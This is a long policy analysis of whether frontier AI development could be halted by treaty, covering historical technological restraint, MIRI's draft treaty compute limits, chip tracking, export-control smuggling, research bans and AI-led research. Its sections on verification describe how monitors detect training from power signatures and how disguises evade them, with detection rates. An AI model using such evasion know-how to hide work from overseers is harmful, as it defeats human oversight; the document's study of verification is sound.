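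But nobody had tried to stop this work, so the case can't show that a ban would have failed. Nobody built a new technology, either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, far more than any computer could store. It would also help to know how many of OpenAI's other results Anthropic's models had reached by then, because people notice a coincidence more readily than its absence. Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so even very capable systems leave most problems unsolved.

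### Technologies that people did not pursue

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has counted about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, though many still need proper study. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb with 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

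Few of these are cases of people resisting something they badly wanted. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looked specifically for such cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which lists technologies that seem very valuable but that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have, out of concern about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and the genetic modification of humans. AI Impacts went on to study such cases as "resisted technological temptations". Grace adds that countries often hold back without a treaty, because people in different places share the same worries or copy one another.

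One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, after an early trial raised fears that vaccination could cause rheumatic fever. Nobody had licensed a vaccine by the mid-2020s, about twenty years after the rule ended, so the rule can't have been the only obstacle. Nuclear power is a better example of a valuable technology that people resisted, but they resisted it country by country, and France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear plants. Grace's cases show that a large reward doesn't guarantee rapid adoption. They provide less evidence about whether every country could give up the same technology.

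### Forgotten cases and easy ones

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but they rarely hear about the ones nobody built, some of which are described only in files that are still secret. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, because governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could.

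Some technologies are abandoned because they aren't useful enough. The United States spent about fifteen years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling it in 1961. The crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor, and long-range missiles could do the job better. The Soviet Union abandoned the idea too. When two rivals drop a weapon without an agreement, they probably didn't want it very much. The same may be true of radioactive dust, the weapon imagined in Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory", which the American, British and Soviet governments allLooked into and abandoned in reality.

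Other entries on Maas's list are doubtful for different reasons. Maas includes the Tokugawa ban on firearms, but local records show thousands of guns in villages. Maas also says treaties ended weather control in the Vietnam War, but the Americans stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, after the press had exposed the programme, and the treaty against it dates from 1977.

Some cases of restraint may also prove temporary. The United States cancelled a cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet in 1964, which Maas counts as a success for restraint, and in 2017 that restraint still appeared to have held for half a century. But Russia announced in 2018 that it was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and in October 2025 it said that one had flown 14,000 kilometres.

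Neither side can give a success rate, because Merton had no count of the discoveries that nobody made and Maas has no count of the technologies that people might have held back. A fairer test would choose technologies without looking at the outcome, and include only those that were feasible, that were valuable to somebody able to build them, and that others tried to stop. Nobody has done this on a large scale, and it would be hard to decide which technologies were feasible, since the best proof is that somebody built them.

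### Conditions that favour restraint

The cases still suggest when restraint is easier. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas names three features that help: a long and uncertain path with nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in charge of the work, and public dislike of the technology. These features and the earlier bans and moratoriums suggest six conditions that make restraint easier: scarce and visible inputs, few groups able to do the work, little to gain by cheating, a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, shared fear of the technology, and good substitutes. People chose most of these cases knowing how they had ended, so the conditions are informed guesses.

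AI partly meets the first two conditions. The chips for frontier training are scarce and visible, but better algorithms are much harder to see. Few organisations can train a frontier model, but others soon catch up, so more groups can reach any fixed level of ability each year. Supporters of a halt expect chip controls to keep the number of capable groups small, while sceptics expect algorithmic progress to defeat those controls. Epoch AI's range of estimates for that progress is wide enough for either side to be right.

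The gain from cheating is the greatest obstacle to restraining AI. Developers can sell each improved model and use the money to train the next, whereas a partly developed atomic bomb could not be sold. The expected gain also depends on beliefs about control. Suppose a government would gain *G* from superintelligence if it kept control of it and lose *L* if it did not, and puts the chance of losing control at *p*. Leaving aside any punishment, cheating looks worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or when *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%. A government that agreed with Scher and colleagues about the danger would not think cheating worthwhile. One that put *p* at 5% would go ahead, and experts' estimates of *p* differ by much more than the gap between 5% and 10%.

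There is no natural place to draw the line either, which was already a weakness of the 2023 letter asking for a pause. A limit in FLOP would be exact but arbitrary. Some people think an arbitrary limit is good enough, since drivers obey speed limits that are also arbitrary. Others expect constant disputes over where to set it.

In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, Maas judged public aversion to AI to be weak. Fear of AI has spread since then, and the backers of the 2026 statement warn of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. But fear helps a ban only when people fear the technology more than they fear a rival who has it. Several governments built atomic bombs because they feared a rival would have one.

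Substitutes make restraint easier. When governments agreed in 1987 to cut the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, chemical companies could develop and sell replacements. If frontier AI development stopped, people could still use existing models and specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes. Supporters of a halt believe these could provide many of AI's benefits in medicine and science. Opponents doubt this, and a military that wants better AI than its rivals would be unlikely to accept a specialised scientific system as a substitute.

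## Could AI training be stopped by controlling chips?

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control. People can memorize a new method and copy data or a finished model's weights, but someone has to manufacture, ship and power every chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips at once. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling.

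Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to enforce AI treaties, lists the bottlenecks. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wanted a secret supply of frontier chips would have to reproduce most of this supply chain. China is openly trying to do so, and its industry already produces some notable AI chips.

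### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty of November 2025 around these bottlenecks. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP, so that nobody can turn an old model into a much stronger one.

A developer needs permission for a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer has to show the treaty's technical staff the training code and data in advance, and may use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both agree in writing. Smaller runs don't need permission. The technical staff can make exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and other uses they consider safe.

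Grok 4 used about 500 times the upper limit on training compute, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in mid-2025, used about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they limit compute instead and leave a margin for better algorithms.

A second rule requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on a task. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders. It uses the same limits and calls its numbers best guesses. The draft notes that 16 chips is twice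 the number the book calls clearly safe.

### What 16 chips can do

Suppose someone trains a model on 16 unmonitored chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work, together they manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate, the owner of 16 chips could cross the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days without anyone knowing, but would need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to cross the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

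Scher and colleagues' two estimates are two years and 7.3 days. They assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which lets an H100 do about twice as many operations a second. Two years is still a long time to spend training a model that would have been behind the frontier in 2025. But both estimates assume that training methods don't improve, which the draft's separate research rules are meant to ensure.

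Larger groups of chips are much faster. The table uses the 40% assumption, and its last column shows when the drafters expect governments to have found and registered groups of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
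| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |

The treaty's text gives governments 120 days to register every group of chips above the limit, but the search for groups of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years, according to an appendix. In that time, someone could finish a forbidden training run on forty hidden chips.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are. To find the rest, governments would order owners to report their chips and compare the reports with sales records from Nvidia and server makers such as Dell. They could also buy chips from owners, interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, and infiltrate smuggling networks. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre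 and could conceal one.

These methods work less well on small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. A treaty requires finding existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding existing chips to fail first as the limit falls.

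They use Epoch AI's public count of 20.2 million frontier chips to illustrate the problem. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a company, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million it had not traced to a company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Most of the 4.5 million are probably not hidden, since some belong to smaller companies that nobody has counted separately, and governments can demand records that Epoch AI cannot see. But 4,500 chips, a thousandth of that number, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under a week if they were as fast as H100s and someone gathered them in one place.

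A government can also hide chips from the other members, because the officials who search each country work for that country's government. The draft therefore lets foreign inspectors check samples of sales records, accompany shipments and visit suspicious sites, and it relies on spies and whistleblowers for the rest.

### Tracking new chips

Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factories that make its processor and memory, through packaging and testing, to a monitored data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

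Treaty members could normally buy chips from one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of the machines that make chips. A country that left the treaty could use the chips it had bought for only a few years, but if it had acquired a factory, it could keep producing new ones for much longer.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of the plan would still work well even if the limit fell, because the industry has so few factories that governments could stop all production if tracking failed. Good tracking would also make hidden stocks less dangerous over time, since nobody could replace the chips as they aged.

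### Telling training from inference

The treaty allows people to keep using existing models, so inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips constantly share their updates to the weights. Chips that answer users' questions mostly receive and send text, which is far less data.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that a large training run needs to exchange. The data centre would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code. However, the method would become weaker if someone found a way to train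 models with much less communication.

Inspectors could also check how the chips' computing time was used. The operator would declare every job, and inspectors would repeat some of them on a computer that both sides trust, then check that the declared jobs add up to everything the chips could have done. The accounting would have to be very precise, because a forbidden training run could be a small share of the total. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.8% of their time. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty detecting small diversions at large plutonium plants.

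Electricity meters may help detect AI training. In each step of training, the chips compute and then communicate, so a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm like this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a whole building's meter readings and searched them for the rhythm, using a technique borrowed from sonar. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

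They then tested eight ways of disguising a run. The best one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but in small training experiments it required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, inspectors watching 1,000 honest data centres could expect about one false alarm a day, and more if other machinery there had a similar rhythm. The bigger weakness is that nobody has tried the method on a real data centre.

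Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did use real hardware, but only one chip. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it trained or ran 17 AI models or did other work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69%, and tested the software on each one after showing it examples of the others. It detected at least 99% of the runs for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule aimed at that disguise. An inspectorate would need physical access to the chips, and probably staff on site, to keep operators from tampering with the sensors.

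Most of this technology isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around this equipment until engineers have done much more research. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Governments could start on those soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a project whose members were loyal.

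Some of that research has since appeared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a group of chips, but the method is not designed to find undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues use an outside estimate that chips with reliable built-in monitoring would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then need more time to replace or adapt existing chips.

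Human inspectors can make up for much of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, although it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. As a crude fallback, the draft treaty requires owners to switch off a chip if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. Governments could therefore begin a halt without the new technology, but they might have to give up more of the existing AI services that the treaty is supposed to protect.

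### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of chip controls, and smugglers have got around them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably already been smuggled into China. Even 100,000, if someone could run them all together, would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about five months.

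On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking the company's advanced chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he mentions a new Nvidia tool for detecting smuggling but says that no company can stop smuggling alone.

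Senators also wanted to know how many chips had gone to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complains that they did not find out. His article *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of passing chips to China. Citing the *New York Times*, he writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore company took it over. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was not Chinese on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed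 was diverting chips.

In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that some Chinese developers had used advanced American chips without having to smuggle them, by accessing them remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, announced a rule against this in mid-November 2026, four years after the first controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. With some exceptions, they also need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

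Despite the controls, Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier. They have chips bought legally or made by Chinese firms, and they can learn from published research. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is similar to the gap Epoch AI found between open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the best closed ones. It is hard to tell how much of this gap the controls created, because Chinese companies might have trailed without them anyway.

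The leaks are a bad sign for a treaty, but a treaty would operate under different conditions. American export controls try to keep chips from a government that wants them, sellers lose money by obeying, and officials seldom see a chip again after it leaves the country. Under the draft treaty, China would help search for chips on its own territory, and inspectors would count them at their destination. A shell company could still buy chips, but it would have to show them to inspectors. These advantages would disappear if either government secretly decided to cheat, because it could protect the smugglers.

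### Military sites and existing models

Armies and intelligence agencies also have data centres, and they are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. The draft allows sensitive sites to have fewer visits and more automated monitoring. The major military powers might not sign without this concession. However, a secret military site is also where a government would most likely put a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them if they come to see AI as decisive for their security. The United States and China would have to negotiate how much each could see of the other's military computing. Other members might object if the two countries gave themselves easier terms.

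The treaty also comes too late for some models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had openly released the weights of many of them. The draft only limits further training of these models, to 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips at 40% utilisation would reach that limit in about six months, so the owner of an unregistered group of chips could break the rule.

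Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. By a high estimate, Anthropic's model used about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to find its 3-SAT method. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about six hours at 40% utilisation, although utilisation is usually lower when generating text. That model's weights are not public, but the best open-weight models have been only months behind.

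Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem enough to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once developers had trained a model that could bring it much closer, or that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

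## Could research into better AI methods be banned?

Under the draft treaty, 16 unmonitored chips would need five years to reach the upper limit on training. That is reassuring only while a dangerous model still takes that much compute, and researchers keep finding ways to use less. Scher and colleagues assume, from a 2024 study, that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would then need, five years later,

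10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do that in about a week at 40% utilisation. The run would also use less than 10²² FLOP, so the owner would not need permission.

The limit would protect people less each year as the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, then in under six years a model as capable as Grok 4, which used about 500 times the limit, could be trained without exceeding it. If it falls tenfold a year, this would be possible in under three. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

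### How fast methods improve

Most newer estimates are higher than threefold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold. In December 2025 MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* put the likely figure for the following year at about twentyfold, with an 80% range from twofold to two-hundredfold. *Catch-up* progress is the reduction in compute needed to match an existing result, which is the relevant measure for a small group trying to copy a banned model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses what companies charge to run open models of a given ability, and gets about threefold after removing the part of the price fall that comes from cheaper hardware.

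| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP capability needs only 10²² | Training time on 16 chips after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 | 8 weeks |
| 3× | Draft treaty | 4.2 | 1 week |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 26 minutes |
| 20× | MIRI's guess for 2026 | 1.5 | 49 seconds |

In the lower right corner of the table, a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes under a minute to train on 16 chips. Nobody expects that, so either the fastest rates can't last five years or they don't measure what they seem to. Epoch AI explains one way they can mislead. Analysts often fit a line to the training compute of similarly able models over time, but they may have only a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar ability and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models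 alone would show training compute falling fivefold a month, or about 240-million-fold a year.

Some of the gain also comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The method is public and many strong models have public weights, so a ban on new research would not stop developers from using it. But because the small model mostly learns what the larger one can already do, distillation helps more people reach an existing level of ability and does much less to raise the highest level.

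### Does better research need bigger computers?

If researchers can only find better methods with a lot of compute, limits on chips would slow their work too, and governments might not need a separate ban. The evidence is mixed on whether this research needs that much compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. They estimated from other studies that the improvements they had not tested added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than a hundredfold in small models.

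Most of the rest seems to appear only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended these trends to 2023 compute levels, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

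This suggests that someone with 16 chips would benefit less from new methods than the table implies. The evidence is thin, though. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as much compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of what such a pattern could mean. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the training compute and *C* the resulting capability. Economists usually assume that *C* = *A* × *T*, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. In an extreme alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms stop helping once *A* reaches *T*. In that case, a treaty that fixed *T* would also cap *C* at *T*², however much research improved the algorithms.

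A less comforting explanation in the same paper is that developers may have found methods that favour large computers because they were building ever larger computers. If a treaty took large computers away, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work on small ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests they might find some. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute, but finds that technical improvements matter most below the frontier, where they fit existing abilities into smaller and cheaper models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result.

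Developing a better method can also take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in pre-training, and worked out how much compute the original researchers had needed for each. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took around 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine, and 16 H100s could repeat them in under two hours.

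These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea works in a large model. Engineers at AI companies report that many ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint. The compute used to develop new improvements has also been growing about two and a half times a year. If that continues to 2028, a typical improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's upper limit. Chip limits would make it harder to tell which ideas work in large models, but people could still come up with ideas and test them on a small scale.

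### What the draft treaty forbids

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no way to do without them. They are concerned about sudden jumps in progress as well as the steady yearly improvement. By one estimate, the transformer cut the required compute 7.2-fold, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate, and nobody would have had much warning. They also worry that somebody will find an entirely different approach that needs very few chips.

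Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research. The first is better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs. The second is training spread over many sites, which could escape the inspectors. The third is better ways to manufacture AI chips. The fourth is more efficient chip designs, because efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. The article leaves researchers free to work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks.

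A research division in the treaty's technical body would sort restricted work into *controlled* research, which could continue under monitoring, and *banned* research. Countries would not be allowed to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, supply chips for it, or help people collaborate on it. The list is long because a company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

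Article IX deals with enforcement. Each country must set up an agency that stays in touch with researchers working close to the boundary of what is banned, punishes violations, and gives people a secure way to report a forbidden discovery made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member country, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The officials could also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside organisations such as former AI companies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes further and proposes monitoring AI researchers' computers.

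Many of these researchers would lose their jobs under the treaty, and neither article includes any help for them. In their commentary, the drafters cite the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a sign that incentives can supplement punishment. A similar program for AI researchers would cost more, because Soviet physicists in the early 1990s often had trouble getting paid at all, while leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year.

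### How many people inspectors would have to watch

The number of researchers to monitor depends on how much skill it takes to make progress. Scher and colleagues collected figures for several groups. Six technical reports on leading models list 2,708 contributors in total, which they round up to 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish names. The head of one of Amazon's AI laboratories said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

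Suppose officials interview each person four times a year, and each interviewer can do 200 interviews a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Up to 20 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 100 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 | 1,400 |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | 20,000 |
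| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 200,000 for every 10 million |

Governments could easily monitor the first two groups, and probably the third. The last group includes students who have taken an online course, and no government could usefully interview them all. The scheme therefore relies on advanced skills staying rare. Those skills may spread, because the people who have them can teach others, and under a treaty that lasted decades, governments would have to keep track of each new generation.

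*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce a ban or check that others are keeping it. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary espionage to work best against secret projects. Governments could offer informants asylum for their families, or money. The American financial regulator pays fraud whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Undercover officers could pose as recruiters for an illegal project. For known organisations, Scher favours software that reads all their code and alerts a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious. The list also includes lie detectors, though scientists have not shown that these screen people reliably.

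Most of the effect might come from the law itself. If research into better AI became a crime, companies would stop paying for it and most researchers would work on something else. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would stretch the 4.2 years in the table's threefold row to 42 years. Scher calls his figure speculative, and progress might slow by less than effort does, because the people who carried on might include a well-funded government team with the best researchers in the country.

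### Where the boundary is hard to draw

As with virus research, officials would have to judge work by results that nobody has yet seen. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, tested the design mainly on translating English into German and French. Under Article VIII, the researchers could truthfully have said that they were working on a specific application. Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into pieces that many language models use, also came from research on translation. Other improvements hardly look like AI research. One on Barnett's list, FlashAttention, performs the same mathematics as earlier software but uses the chip's memory more efficiently.

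A narrow rule would have missed all three, and a rule broad enough to catch them would cover a good deal of ordinary computer science. The drafters would let the research division settle such questions as they come up, much as an American agency does with nuclear secrets. Scher's catalogue adds a system in which researchers at high-risk organisations register their plans in advance. This would protect researchers from breaking the rules by accident and make it harder to pass off a deliberate breach as an accident. Somebody would still have to predict the results, which Scher concedes is inherently difficult.

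The ban on teaching and publishing would also face a challenge in American courts. The drafters cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear data as a precedent, but they acknowledge that no court has settled whether it is constitutional. They also cite the old export rules on encryption, which a federal court ruled unconstitutional in the *Bernstein* case. Governments could avoid part of the problem by restricting experiments and funding instead of speech, but that would do less to contain a method that can be described on one page. The United States might be legally unable to enforce a rule that it had asked China to accept, while China's government would face no comparable obstacle from its courts.

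Small groups worry Scher and colleagues more than large ones. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a project with many researchers and chips, but they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers. Inspectors would have a second chance to catch such a group if its idea required a large training run, because the code they review would contain a method that isn't on the approved list. The group could avoid this inspection by using hidden chips or by finding a method that never needs a large run. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would fail if an approach that needs very little compute succeeded.

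Safety research creates a different problem, because it can also make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned about safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgments of its behaviour when nobody could write down exactly what it should do. OpenAI later used the technique to make its language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into ChatGPT. An inspector in 2017 would have had good reasons both to approve the research and to forbid it.

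The draft treaty can't simply ban work like this, since the drafters want the halt to last until researchers can reliably make AI safe. They suggest that governments wait for a field with years of success at such problems. Safety researchers could still study existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations. But a new way to train a safer model would also be a new training method, so officials would have to approve it before anyone used it in a monitored run. Such research fits most naturally in the controlled category, where officials would have to decide, case by case, whether a result that made models both safer and more useful should be developed further.

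### When AI does the research

So far the researchers have been people, with careers, colleagues and something to lose. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a rougher sign of the same change at OpenAI. Contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex added code that represented very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

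Most of the methods in Article IX are useless against an AI system. Officials can't monitor its employment or threaten it with prison, and anyone with the weights can make more copies of it. Scher argues that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will no longer need experts, only compute. It would also employ fewer people who might reveal it. Defectors helped to expose Iraq's calutrons and the Soviet germ weapons programme.

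Scher does see one advantage. Governments can watch an AI system constantly without violating anybody's privacy or right to a fair hearing, at least if they don't also watch its users.

Research by AI might also make methods improve much faster. Whether progress speeds itself up depends on how much each extra unit of research improves the methods. Suppose that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI by 2ʳ. If *r* is greater than 1, each improvement lets AI systems do enough extra research to bring the next one sooner. If it is less than 1, the process gradually slows. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. They may also be too high, because they include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from research. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the subject, considers a runaway acceleration less likely than he used to, but still sees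 a roughly 15% chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in a single year. That would cut a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10¹⁹, which 16 chips could do in half an hour.

An Epoch AI report from July 2026 argues that even millions of AIs doing research could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results. They would also still have to test their ideas, and a halt that kept large groups of chips under inspection would restrict their experiments as much as those of human researchers.

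### Could inspectors monitor inference?

An AI system does its research through inference, so governments would have to check what people ask trained models to do. AI companies already run software that checks conversations for signs of forbidden uses, such as making biological weapons. Scher thinks the companies could extend these checks to AI research without much trouble.

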